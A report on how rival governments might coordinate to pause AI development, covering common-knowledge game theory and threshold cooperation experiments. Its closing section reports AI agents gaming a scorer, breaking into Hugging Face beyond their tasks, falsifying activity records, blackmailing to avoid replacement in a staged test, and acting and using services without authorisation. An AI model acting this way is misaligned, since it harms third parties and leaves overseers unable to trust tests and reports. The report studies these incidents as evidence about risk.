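|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2 each | 0 each |
| Both race | 0 each | 2 each |
| Only one pauses | −4 for the one that pauses, 0 for the other | −4 for the one that pauses, 0 for the other |

Only A finds out whether the danger is real. If the two leaders can't communicate, they do best by always racing, which earns each an average of 1.02. If the truth were common knowledge, they could earn 2 every time.

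Suppose A's computer sends B a message if and only if the danger is real. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one in ten chance of being lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. With these payoffs, a leader who knows the danger is real should pause only if he is at least two-thirds sure that the other will.

1. When the danger is not real, A has nothing to gain by pausing, so A races.
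2. Suppose B has received nothing. Either there is no danger, which had a 51 per cent chance, or there is and the network lost the message, which had a 4.9 per cent chance. B is therefore about 91 per cent sure that there is no danger and that A is racing. B races.
3. Suppose A has sent a warning and received no reply. Either the warning went missing, which had a 10 per cent chance, or B's reply did, which had a 9 per cent chance. A therefore thinks it about 53 per cent likely that B received nothing and is racing, as in step 2. A can be at most 47 per cent sure that B will pause, so A races.
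4. Suppose B has received the warning, confirmed it and heard no more. By the same arithmetic, it is about 53 per cent likely that the confirmation went missing, in which case A is racing, as in step 3. B races too.

The same calculation applies to every later message. After 17 confirmations, both leaders know that the danger is real, and each knows a great deal about what the other knows, but they still race. They would race even with a better network, because if it lost only one message in a million, the last sender would think it slightly more likely than not that his own message had been lost.

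Rubinstein admitted that most people would expect a different result. The argument works only if each leader believes that the other will follow the reasoning back to the first step. The philosopher Harvey Lederman has shown that if one leader thinks it likely enough that the other will pause regardless, the two can pause together after a few messages.

The paradox also depends on the payoffs. Suppose the network lost one message in a hundred and a leader needed to be only 48 per cent confident that the other would pause, as calculated earlier for one version of the race. The argument would then fail at step 3, because A could be almost 50 per cent sure that B would pause. The paradox is therefore most worrying where a leader who paused alone would lose a great deal.

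### When near-certainty is enough

The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed that common p-belief, the weaker form of common knowledge, can support joint action if p is high enough given the payoffs. In the example above, p would have to be at least two-thirds.

Their most surprising result is that the leaders can both pause if the automatic replies are switched off and A can send only one warning. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that the warning will arrive. If A pauses, and B pauses on receiving the warning, A can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4, or 1.4, which is better than the 0 from racing. If B receives the warning, B knows that A will pause. The leaders know less about each other than they did after 17 confirmations, but they can pause because A is no longer waiting for a reply and so isn't worried by silence.

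A mediator can produce the same effect. *Coordination in an Email Game without "Almost Common Knowledge"* (2003) describes a version of the game in which a third party informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can choose the riskier joint action if the mediator's messages fail rarely enough. With the payoffs above, if each message has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost, a leader who receives the warning is 90 per cent sure that the other has received it too. Pausing is then worthwhile, and would remain so unless the mediator lost more than a third of the messages.

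The calculation assumes that whoever receives a warning believes it. If A is 80 per cent sure that B saw the warning, and 80 per cent sure that B would believe it if they saw it, then A is only 64 per cent sure that B saw and believed it. This is just short of the required two-thirds, so A would race. Governments that work hard to deliver a warning may still fail because they give too little thought to whether the other side trusts it.

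### Public events

An old puzzle shows how much announcing a fact can achieve even when everyone already knows it. Some versions are about muddy children, and the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is set at a barbecue. Several people are eating spare ribs, and two of them, Cathy and Mark, have sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face but their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone messy has wiped their face.

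Everyone knew this already. But Cathy could see only one messy face, Mark's, so she had thought that he might see only clean ones. After the announcement, she reasons that if he did, he would realise his own face was messy and wipe it at the first bell. He doesn't, so he must see another messy face, which can only be hers. Mark reasons the same way about her, and both wipe their faces at the second bell. With ten messy diners, it would take ten bells.

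Cathy learned something from Mark's failure to move because he was certain to act as soon as he knew. If two leaders jointly announced a danger and neither then acted, each would learn much less from the other's inaction, because it might be due to disbelief, a hostile legislature or a slow bureaucracy.

The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that ceremonies work in a similar way. People watching a coronation learn little about who the king is, but each can see that everyone else is watching. Chwe has also studied how the pattern of communication affects whether people act. Suppose each of four states is willing to pause if at least three of the four, including itself, will. Four private channels connect them, and each state knows how willing its direct contacts are.

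If the four channels form a ring, nobody pauses. Each state knows that it and both its neighbours are willing, but neither neighbour knows whether the other is. If the channels instead connect three states in a triangle and link the fourth state to one of them, the three pause, because each knows that all three are willing and that the other two know it. So a three-way conversation can achieve what the same number of private channels around a ring cannot. However, *Faulty Communication* extends the electronic mail game to several players and finds that joint action can remain impossible when they meet publicly but never all at once.

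Some philosophers doubt that even a public event produces full common knowledge. Lederman argues that two people, Alice and Bob, could look at a toy boat with a mast 300 centimetres tall and still lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 centimetres, even though it seems obvious that they have it. Because eyesight is imprecise, Alice, who sees 300 centimetres, can't rule out that Bob sees 299. If he did, he couldn't rule out that she sees 298, and 200 such steps lead down to 100. Daniel Immerman replies that the chain breaks whenever people can exclude some of the heights in between, for example because they know that no masts of those sizes exist.

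Vague language raises a similar problem for governments. A leader who reads "serious risk" as 30 per cent may suspect that his rival reads it as 20, and that the rival thinks he means 10. Stating a number would prevent these doubts, but it would also be harder to agree on.

### What diplomacy can add to private briefings

A summit can make a belief common knowledge between two leaders, as reading the briefing aloud did in the earlier example, but officials and company directors at home will have to rely on what the leaders say about it afterwards. Other powers with large AI industries may not even hear that the subject came up.

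Once two presidents have publicly signed a joint declaration, officials and companies in both countries can read it and expect their counterparts to have read it too. The text is also more likely to survive a change of government than a remembered conversation is. But negotiators often get rivals to sign by choosing words that each can interpret in its own way. Even though everyone then knows the text, they cannot be sure what the others take it to mean.

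A joint scientific panel could act as the mediator by giving both governments the same findings at the same time. More importantly, it could make the findings easier to trust. If B's own scientists helped to write a warning, B will find it harder to dismiss as a trick, and A will know this. The panel would achieve little if either leader ignored his scientists or suspected that the other side's members were under orders.

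A hotline would probably do little to create a shared belief, but it could help to maintain one. Suppose both sides have agreed to pause, and A's satellites then show that one of B's data centres is drawing an unusual amount of power. A quick explanation from B might prevent A from concluding that the pause is over. On a telephone, each leader can hear the other respond, so a call is more like a meeting than like the electronic mail game. If the line carries only written messages, the two sides should agree in advance how many confirmations they will exchange, so that neither reads anything into the silence afterwards.

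### Why open disagreement should not last

In the four-world story, leader A thinks the real world is 1 or 2, only one of which ends in catastrophe, so A puts the risk at a half. Leader B thinks it could be 1, 2 or 3, and still only one of these ends in catastrophe, so B puts the risk at a third. Each can work out the other's estimate. But B doesn't know that A knows B's estimate, because if the real world were 3, A would be unsure of it.

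Now B states his estimate aloud. Everyone now knows that the real world is not 4, since in world 4 B would have been certain of catastrophe. A replies that his own estimate is still a half. If the real world were 3, A would have dropped his estimate to zero on hearing B, so B can now rule out world 3 and raises his own estimate to a half. They have come to agree by exchanging only three numbers and none of their scientists' findings.

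Aumann proved that something like this must always happen. If two people start with the same probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. In his proof, the set of worlds that his procedure produces divides exactly into groups of worlds that A can't tell apart. If A's estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group, so it must also be the probability of catastrophe across the whole set. The same reasoning applies to B's estimate, so both estimates are the probability of the same event within the same set and must be equal.

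So if two leaders have openly compared estimates and still disagree, at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. They may have started from different assumptions, for example about how often a trained system acquires goals that nobody intended. In that case repeating their forecasts won't help, and their scientists should compare the assumptions. Or one of them may not believe the other's figure. The theorem requires that people trust each other's reports, and a leader who wants his rival to stop has an obvious reason to exaggerate. They may also be reasoning badly. Aumann noted that people who respect each other often disagree, and passed on the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may ignore unpleasant information.

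Two leaders can agree on a risk estimate without learning what the other knows. Suppose a system is dangerous only if it has exactly one of two hidden flaws, and each flaw has an even chance of being present. A's scientists have tested for one and B's for the other. Each leader still puts the risk at 50 per cent, so they agree at once and have no reason to talk further. Had they shared their test results, they would have known for certain whether the system was dangerous. Comparing evidence is therefore more useful than comparing estimates, and a joint panel is better placed to do it than two presidents.

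Leaders can have equal reason to stop without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe, but each needs some idea of whether the other's expected loss is large enough to justify stopping.

### Reasons to keep a fear private

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* (2025) that people often take care to avoid common knowledge, which may help explain why leaders don't rush to create it even if it could save both sides from ruin. Someone who declines an invitation to come up for coffee has probably understood it as a sexual advance, and the person who made it probably knows this. They can still carry on as colleagues because neither has said so openly. Diplomats hint for similar reasons. A president who privately hints to a rival that he is afraid can deny it later if the rival doesn't respond, or if the story reaches his opponents at home.

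Candour can also weaken a leader's bargaining position. If the country that is ahead announces that it is terrified of catastrophe, it should expect to have to offer its rival more to join a pause.

Once a president has publicly called superintelligence a threat to human survival, voters will want to know why his government still helps companies build it. A president who isn't sure he can restrain those companies may prefer to say nothing. This is a reason to explore an agreement in private and announce it once both sides know what they can deliver.

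In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes how people misrepresent their wishes because of social pressure, which he calls preference falsification. He uses it to explain why communist governments in eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months. Many people privately disliked them, but few knew how many others did. Officials who privately fear an AI race might be in a similar position if they each support it because their colleagues seem to.

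But most leaders may actually want to race, and a public discussion would then make that common knowledge instead. While a rival's views are uncertain, a cautious leader can still hope that the rival would pause. If the rival openly dismisses the danger at a summit, the cautious leader loses that hope.

### Whether a frightened rival will comply

So far, this report has discussed what leaders believe about a danger and about each other. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers who understand each other perfectly and still fail to cooperate. Their corn ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help to harvest it. If one farmer, Fiona, helps the other, Alan, first, he will have nothing to gain by helping her later, so he will stay at home. She knows this, so she doesn't help him, and both lose part of their crop. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, if Fiona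 helped and Alan did not, he would get a payoff of 4, his best result, and she would get 0, her worst.

More openness would not help these farmers, who distrust each other because each already knows what the other wants. Dividing the work into small stages may not help either. In a related game, two players take turns deciding whether to continue or stop. They would get 3 each if both continued to the end, but the player with the last move would do better by stopping. The other player can foresee this and would stop one move earlier, and so on back to the start, where the first player ends the game and each gets 1. This reasoning depends on the players knowing a good deal about each other's rationality, so in this game knowing more about each other can leave them worse off.

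A rival's fear is only part of what a leader needs to know. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader can be sincerely afraid of catastrophe and still race against a rival who has paused. A more frightened leader might prefer a joint pause, but to join one he would also have to believe that the other side had stopped and be able to make his own laboratories stop.

Evidence on these points has to come from sources such as electricity use, chip purchases and inspections, which can show what a country is doing without its leader admitting fear. A leader who prefers to keep his fears private might therefore be more willing to accept inspectors than to make a declaration, although inspections raise the secrecy problems described in the previous section.

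## Laboratory experiments on thresholds and public signals

The models described so far assume that players reason in particular ways, and Rubinstein himself doubted that real people would behave as his electronic mail game predicts. Economists and psychologists have since tested volunteers on similar problems, often for small sums of money. In some experiments, groups had to give up enough money to avert a loss for every member. Most groups succeeded when they knew the exact amount needed, but they did much worse when they knew it only roughly. In other experiments, people were much more willing to take a joint risk after a public announcement than after a private message.

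### A disaster with a known edge

The economist Scott Barrett developed a theory of why countries struggle to avoid dangerous climate change. Cutting emissions is ordinarily a prisoner's dilemma, because each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefits with everyone else. If there is a catastrophic threshold and every country knows how large the total cuts must be to avoid it, this can become a coordination game. Each country then prefers to do its share as long as the others do theirs, because failing to do so would bring the catastrophe on itself. But if nobody knows where the threshold lies, one country's cuts only make catastrophe slightly less likely, and leaving the work to others becomes tempting again.

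Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this on 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could give up to 20 poker chips to a joint project, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing a euro each. Every player received 5 cents for each chip anyone gave. If the group gave too few chips, every player lost 15 euros. The instructions did not mention the climate.

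In the simplest version, the players knew that the group needed 150 chips, or 15 each. If the other nine each give 15, the tenth player can avoid losing 15 euros by also giving 15 chips, which costs 5.25 euros after the 5-cent returns. If the other nine give nothing, even 20 chips won't avert the loss, so the tenth player should give nothing too. It is therefore stable for everyone to give 15 chips, and also for everyone to give none.

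In the other four versions, the players knew only a range, such as 100 to 200. A computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold from that range after they had given their chips, with every value equally likely. The best choice for a selfish player then depends on the last dear chip. It costs a euro and returns 5 cents to the buyer, so its net price is 95 cents. It lowers the chance of disaster by 1 divided by the width of the range, and the buyer's expected loss by 15 euros divided by the width. Buying it pays only if

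15 ÷ width > 0.95

which means that the range must be narrower than about 16 chips. More generally, Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line is X/(c − b), where X is the loss, c is the price of a dear chip and b is what the buyer gets back.

Suppose the range is 100 to 200 and nine players have each given all 20 of their chips. If the tenth does the same, the group is safe and the tenth player ends with 10 euros, leaving aside the fee for taking part. If the tenth withholds the ten expensive chips, the risk of disaster rises to 10 per cent, but that player's expected payoff rises to 18 euros. Every player has the same incentive, but if all ten withhold their expensive chips, disaster is almost certain and would leave them with nothing.

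| Threshold | Expected loss avoided by one more dear chip | Average chips per group | Players who gave at least what they had pledged | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it is the 150th chip, otherwise nothing | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 117 | 55% | None |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 113 | 46% | None |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 77 | 18% | None |

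Theory predicts a sharp change between the second and third rows, and Barrett and Dannenberg found one. Every group with the range 145–155 gave at least 148 chips, while no group with the range 140–160 gave more than 139. The six groups in the second row that weren't certain to escape still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of doing so. In the last three rows, only one group had any chance of escaping, and its chance was 7 per cent.

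Before giving any chips, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, and everyone could see these figures. As the range widened from a single number to 100–200, the average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 chips to 15.8, while the average contribution fell by about half, from 15.1 to 7.7. In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had faced a narrow range said they had used their pledges mainly to signal what they meant to give, while those who had faced a wide range said they had mainly wanted to get others to give more. As in the prisoner's dilemma, pledges were a poor guide to what players would do once they stood to gain by breaking them.

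The groups that failed when the threshold was vague had common knowledge of the danger. All ten players had the same instructions, which set out the loss and the range, and had watched the same pledges appear on the screen, so each had good reason to think that the others also knew they faced a shared loss. This casts doubt on the claim that governments would stop if each knew that the others knew of the danger.

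### How bad, how likely and where

The dividing line moves in proportion to the size of the loss. If disaster had cost each player 150 euros instead of 15, groups would have had a reason to cooperate as long as the range was no more than about 158 chips wide, which includes the groups facing 100–200. Someone who fears human extinction might conclude that a vague threshold is good enough, because the loss would be so large.

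That extension is only a calculation. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss at 15 euros throughout, so they did not test whether people would tolerate more vagueness when more was at stake. People may not treat a loss ten times as large as ten times as bad, particularly if nothing like it has ever happened.

The range has to be narrower if players doubt that the loss is real. If they thought crossing the threshold had only a one in ten chance of costing them 150 euros, their expected loss would be 15 euros, and the range would again have to be narrower than about 16 chips. How much players give up by holding back matters just as much. A government that believes restraint means losing a decisive military advantage is like a player who gives up a great deal with each chip.

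The game also differs from an AI race in how contributions combine. Chips add up, so a generous player can make up for a mean one, but one state's restraint cannot make up for another state building an uncontrolled superintelligence. Still, a state deciding whether to take the next step in AI development faces a similar calculation. If it thinks the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the next 100 equal steps, the next step carries a 1 per cent risk. If it thinks the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the next five, the risk is 20 per cent. A leader who would refuse a 20 per cent risk may accept a 1 per cent risk repeatedly. The risk ought to grow as the steps run out, but it won't seem to if each safe step persuades the leader that the danger is further off than he thought.

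An earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that groups could still cooperate when they didn't know exactly how large the loss would be, but failed to when they were uncertain where the threshold was. So two governments that both expect a catastrophe may not need to agree on how bad it would be, but they would have trouble cooperating if one thought the threshold was two years of progress away and the other thought twenty.

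Even the players who faced a wide range knew that every value in it was equally likely, which is an advantage governments don't have. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, also tested groups that did not know the odds. All the groups succeeded when they knew the threshold. Uncertainty about the threshold did harm, and the harm was particularly severe when the odds were unknown too, as they more nearly are for governments facing advanced AI. Groups coped better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly.

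### Warnings halfway through

Barrett and Dannenberg's players made a single decision, and what they knew about the threshold never changed. Governments decide repeatedly, and their scientists may learn more about a danger as it approaches. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a game designed to reflect these conditions. The researchers recruited 240 people, with an average age of 24, from an Australian university and put them in groups of six.

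Each player started with 40 dollars and could give 0, 2 or 4 dollars in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every player lost 90 per cent of the money they had kept. Players made proposals and pledges before the first round and again before the sixth, and after each round they could see what everyone had given.

There were four versions, with ten groups in each. Some players knew that the threshold was 120 dollars. The rest knew only that it lay between 0 and 240 dollars. In two of the versions with an uncertain threshold, players received an unexpected warning just before the sixth round that narrowed the range, to 84–156 dollars in one and 108–132 dollars in the other.

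| What the players knew | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss | Average total per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold was $120 | 90% | 90% | $119 |
| It was between $0 and $240 | 30% | 42% | $101 |
| The same, narrowed halfway to $84–156 | 40% | 38% | $109 |
| The same, narrowed halfway to $108–132 | 70% | 61% | $124 |

The first column of results compares what each group gave with the middle of its threshold range, which was always 120 dollars. The second accounts for luck, since a group that gave less could still reach the threshold if the computer drew a low one.

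Only the narrow warning clearly changed how much players gave. Contributions jumped in the sixth round, and in the second half of the game they were significantly higher than in groups that received no warning. The evidence that the warning prevented disasters is weaker. The share of groups that avoided disaster rose from 30 to 70 per cent, but with only ten groups in each version, a gap at least that big would occur about 18 per cent of the time even if the warning had no effect. Hurlstone and colleagues think a larger experiment would probably have confirmed the improvement.

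The groups that received the narrow warning also stopped short of safety. Giving 132 dollars, or 22 each, would have guaranteed that they avoided the loss, but only two of the ten groups did so. Most aimed for about 120 dollars, or 20 each, which left a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Self-interest, and not just carelessness, may explain this. In the researchers' model, selfish players would stop at about 125 dollars, because someone who has already given 20 has only 18 left to lose. If negotiators behave the same way, they may aim for the middle of their scientists' range when only its cautious end is safe.

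The results were more hopeful for groups that never learned more than the 0 to 240 range. The model predicted that selfish players would give a total of about 11 dollars, but these groups gave 101, close to the 107 that would have been best for the group as a whole. They had a 42 per cent chance of escaping, whereas groups facing the widest range in the one-round game had almost no chance. Watching one another for ten rounds may have helped, although the two games also differed in other ways.

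*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a follow-up by Hurlstone, White and Newell, tested what happens when a warning shows that the danger is closer than anyone thought. They recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 200 tokens per group. When the players knew that their group had to give 100 tokens, every group succeeded. When they knew that it had to give 150, or three-quarters of its tokens, only 64 per cent of groups did. Barrett's theory allows for success in both cases, since full cooperation is stable whenever the threshold is known, but at the higher threshold exact knowledge was often not enough. A government that expects great wealth from superintelligence might see a halt to its development as similarly expensive.

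Other groups in the follow-up began with a range of 50–150 tokens and learned halfway through that the threshold was really around 150. Of the groups whose warning narrowed the range to 145–155, 36 per cent gave 150 tokens or more, compared with 28 per cent of those that had faced a range of 100–200 from the start, a difference that could easily be chance. The warning did lead players to give more. Every group that received the precise version reached 100 tokens, compared with 80 per cent of the groups that received no warning. That was enough for the threshold they had first expected, but most groups with the precise warning still gave too little for the one they actually faced.

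Talking can help when the threshold is known. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which software made three poor players give as much as they could for three rounds while three rich players gave nothing. Most groups kept to that pattern once the players were free to choose. When players could also announce what they intended to give, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor trusted them, and the groups were much more likely to avoid disaster.

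### Choosing a limit instead of finding one

Governments can agree on a limit of their own, even though they cannot make scientists discover a threshold. The climate policy critique *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to prompt action or serve as goals, and warns against confusing them with the temperature targets that governments have chosen.

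In the laboratory, a known threshold worked because falling one chip short cost every player 15 euros. Governments can choose a limit that is just as precise, but slightly exceeding it probably won't cause anything terrible. If states agree to stop training AI systems above a certain size, a state considering going slightly over will know this, so fear of catastrophe alone won't keep it below the limit.

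Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is uncertain, countries must themselves punish those that do too little, as with the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The payoffs in their experiment show that an agreement needs heavier penalties when scientists know less about where the threshold lies. When it lay somewhere between 140 and 160, an expensive chip cost 95 cents and reduced the buyer's expected loss by 75 cents, so a fine of a little over 20 cents for each chip withheld would have made it worth buying. When the range was 100 to 200, the fine would have had to be a little over 80 cents.

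In a computer model described in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* (Góis, Santos and colleagues, 2019), rewards were better at starting cooperation when players thought the risk was low, while penalties were better at keeping it going. This suggests that a government that doubts the danger from AI might join an agreement to gain access to chips or medical discoveries, and later stay in it to avoid losing them.

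### Messengers and loudspeakers

In the threshold games above, everyone in a group had the same information. In *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game*, Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2022) varied what players knew about one another's knowledge. Across three studies with a total of 5,580 people, groups needed a minimum level of contributions to secure a shared benefit. People were more likely to contribute when the threshold was common knowledge than when it was private knowledge. The difference was linked to how many others they expected to contribute and how sure they were of that prediction, which suggests that common knowledge worked by reducing doubt about what others would do.

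Public information could not have the same effect in Barrett and Dannenberg's games with wide threshold ranges, because a selfish player did better by contributing less even if the others could be trusted to contribute.

Researchers have also isolated the effect of knowledge in two-player games. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a larger but riskier one. The four experiments included 1,033 people in total, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

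In the version that Medical Xpress (2015) describes, one player is a butcher and the other a baker. Each can make something that sells on its own, or they can make hot dogs and buns, which earn more if both do it. On a day when the joint product is worth making, the players may learn of it in several ways:

- A messenger tells one player, who has no idea whether the other has heard. This is private knowledge.
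- A messenger also tells the player that the other has heard, and may add that the other knows the player has heard. This is shared knowledge with a limited number of layers.
- A loudspeaker announces it to both at once. This makes it common knowledge.

Thomas said that about 15 per cent of people cooperated when they had private knowledge, about 50 per cent with shared knowledge and 85 per cent with common knowledge. Thomas also said that the figure for private knowledge stayed low even when the team changed the payoffs or the number of people involved. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives slightly lower figures of about 10 per cent for private knowledge and just under half for shared knowledge.

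The joint product earns more only if both partners make it, so success rates differ by a larger ratio than individual rates of cooperation. If two strangers each have a 15 per cent chance of cooperating, both will do so about 2 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent each, they succeed a quarter of the time, and at 85 per cent, nearly three-quarters.

The middle figure is encouraging, because Rubinstein's game implied that a few layers of confirmation might be no better than none. Many people will take a chance once they know that their partner has heard the news, without working through everything the partner might doubt. Two leaders who had learned of each other's fears only through spies or back channels might therefore coordinate better than the strict theory predicts. But if they behaved like these volunteers, they would still do much worse than leaders who had heard the same warning together.

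### What people read into a public event

Thomas and colleagues measured whether people cooperated, which doesn't show what those people thought their partners knew. A loudspeaker might prompt people to act without thinking about what others know, just as some corals release their eggs and sperm at the full moon without any idea of what other corals know. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) examined people's beliefs about what others know directly in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*.

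In the first study, 60 people recruited online read stories about two acquaintances, Edward and Sally. In one, the two are watering their shared garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another, Edward sees the crash alone, and Sally learns from her roommate that it happened and that he saw it. The participants then rated how certain they were that Edward held beliefs such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", with up to six layers of knowledge.

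When the pair had seen the crash together, average certainty fell only from 76 per cent for two layers to 73 per cent for six, although sentences with six layers are notoriously hard to follow. This suggests that people weren't working through the layers one at a time. They seem to have treated the crash as public and accepted the deeper layers for that reason.

The second study used cartoons, in case the wording rather than the idea was causing difficulty. Its 57 participants, also recruited online, watched two library guards notice a student spilling coffee. In the public version, the guards could see the spill and each other, while in the private version, bookshelves hid them from each other. The researchers then showed participants a statement with 18 layers of knowledge, too many for anyone to be expected to follow, and asked which of three commentators they agreed with. One thought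 the guards would know that they both knew, however many layers were added, another thought they would not, and the third thought it was impossible to tell.

After the public spill, 89.5 per cent agreed with the first commentator, compared with 17.5 per cent after the private one. People can evidently reach something very like common knowledge from a public event without listing every step, which removes one objection to the idea that leaders could have common knowledge.

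Strictly speaking, the 17.5 per cent should have been zero, because neither guard in the private version had any reason to think that the other had seen the spill. Participants made the same mistake when each guard had secretly seen the other looking, and in the first study 23 per cent made it when only one of the two characters knew what the other had seen. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to assume that others know what we know.

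In diplomacy, that mistake could do damage in two ways. An official who has read intelligence about a rival's fears may assume that both sides now understand the danger and see no need for a public statement, when the rival doesn't know that anyone has noticed its fears. Or a leader may pause AI development believing that the two sides have an understanding, find that the other side never shared it, and take its continued building as a betrayal. De Freitas and colleagues list misjudging an enemy's resolve among the possible results of such confusion.

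### From volunteers to heads of government

Barrett and Dannenberg recruited students, as did eleven of the twelve earlier threshold experiments they list. Hurlstone and colleagues recruited people on a campus and then online, and De Freitas and colleagues recruited online volunteers. None of these researchers recruited ministers, diplomats or military officers, so their experiments can't show directly how such people would respond.

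Officials might behave more as the theory predicts than students do, because they have more time to think, staff to check their calculations and long experience of rivals who break promises. If so, a vague threshold could do even more damage among governments than it did in Magdeburg, where players facing the widest range still gave 77 chips when a purely selfish group would have given none. But governments also deal with each other for decades, can sign treaties and can punish one another, all of which the one-round game left out.

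Even with better recruitment, the stakes in these experiments would be far smaller than the real ones. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each player a separate 20 euros so that nobody could lose their own money, and let them play five practice rounds first. A head of government deciding about superintelligence would have no practice rounds and might lose everything. That fear could make people more careful than the experiments suggest, or lead them to deny the danger. The players also trusted what the experimenters told them about the loss, whereas a president may not trust whoever warns him.

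These are reasons not to treat the percentages as forecasts. They are also rough measurements of how students behave, because eight successes in ten groups would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 44 and 97 per cent. The experiments are better evidence about causes. Barrett and Dannenberg assigned players to the different ranges at random and changed nothing else, so the extra uncertainty very probably caused the fall in contributions between the 145–155 range and the 140–160 range. If ten people who can read the rules, see each other's pledges and do the sums still fail because the threshold is slightly too vague, governments with far less information have reason to worry that they would fail for the same reason.

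## What the behaviour of AI systems and expert surveys show about the danger

Unlike the volunteers in those experiments, leaders have nobody who can assure them that the danger is real. A leader can share a warning with a rival only as far as he can defend it to the rival's scientists, so it matters which parts people have observed and which they have extrapolated.

People who warn about current AI methods argue that developers can neither specify a system's goals directly nor reliably check them. They also argue that a more capable system can do more harm if its goals are wrong, and that the first serious failure may be irreversible.

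Events in 2026 gave good evidence that training does not precisely control an AI system's goals, and some evidence that tests of these systems can mislead. Nobody has yet seen an irreversible failure, so that part of the argument is still a prediction.

### Goals and tests

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, likens instructing an AI system to drafting a contract. A developer states a task and its limits in ordinary language. Nothing goes wrong if the system can easily do the task within those limits, but otherwise a system trained to succeed will tend to interpret them in a way that lets it succeed, much as a company's lawyers find loopholes in a law.

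OpenAI encountered this problem in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR found that OpenAI had set the agents hacking tasks, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway.

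This is good evidence that training does not reliably produce the goals that developers want. OpenAI wanted agents that would solve security problems, but the agents it got pursued a passing score by means nobody had authorised. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to seize power, because the aim METR identified was to beat a test. OpenAI had also asked these agents to hack, so breaking into a company departed less from their instructions than it would have for an agent booking flights.

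The episode also shows how a test can mislead the people running it. The agents looked for ways to alter their activity records because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers. About 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small, but that figure includes only the falsifications that the investigators noticed. The investigators learned much of what had happened by reading the agents' written reasoning, which often stated their plans openly. As long as developers can read such reasoning, they have a useful way to catch a system pursuing the wrong goal.

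METR's account also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they called the agents often unreliable. They had to let the company remove non-public information, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

Researchers had seen similar conduct in staged experiments. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company, where some of them blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. Critics could fairly object that the experimenters had written a story that led towards blackmail, but that objection does not apply to the agents in July 2026, because nobody had written a story for them. Staged tests might also miss bad behaviour. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review that Bengio chaired, noted that models had become more likely to distinguish a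 test from real use, so a system might behave well in a test because it has recognised it as one.

Other companies have had the same problem. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have reached real systems during testing on several occasions, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망* (최, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to tell users what it had done, continued working without permission and used outside services without authorisation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its scope and engaged in some form of deception. People give agents an enormous number of tasks, so we can't infer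 from 44 cases how common such behaviour is. A company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them will also appear worse than one that doesn't.

The cause of the misbehaviour is less clear than the behaviour itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's remedies would address its cause. Engineers can correct the rewards if a few badly designed ones are to blame, but the problem will return in each new generation of systems if any sufficiently strong pressure to succeed has this effect.

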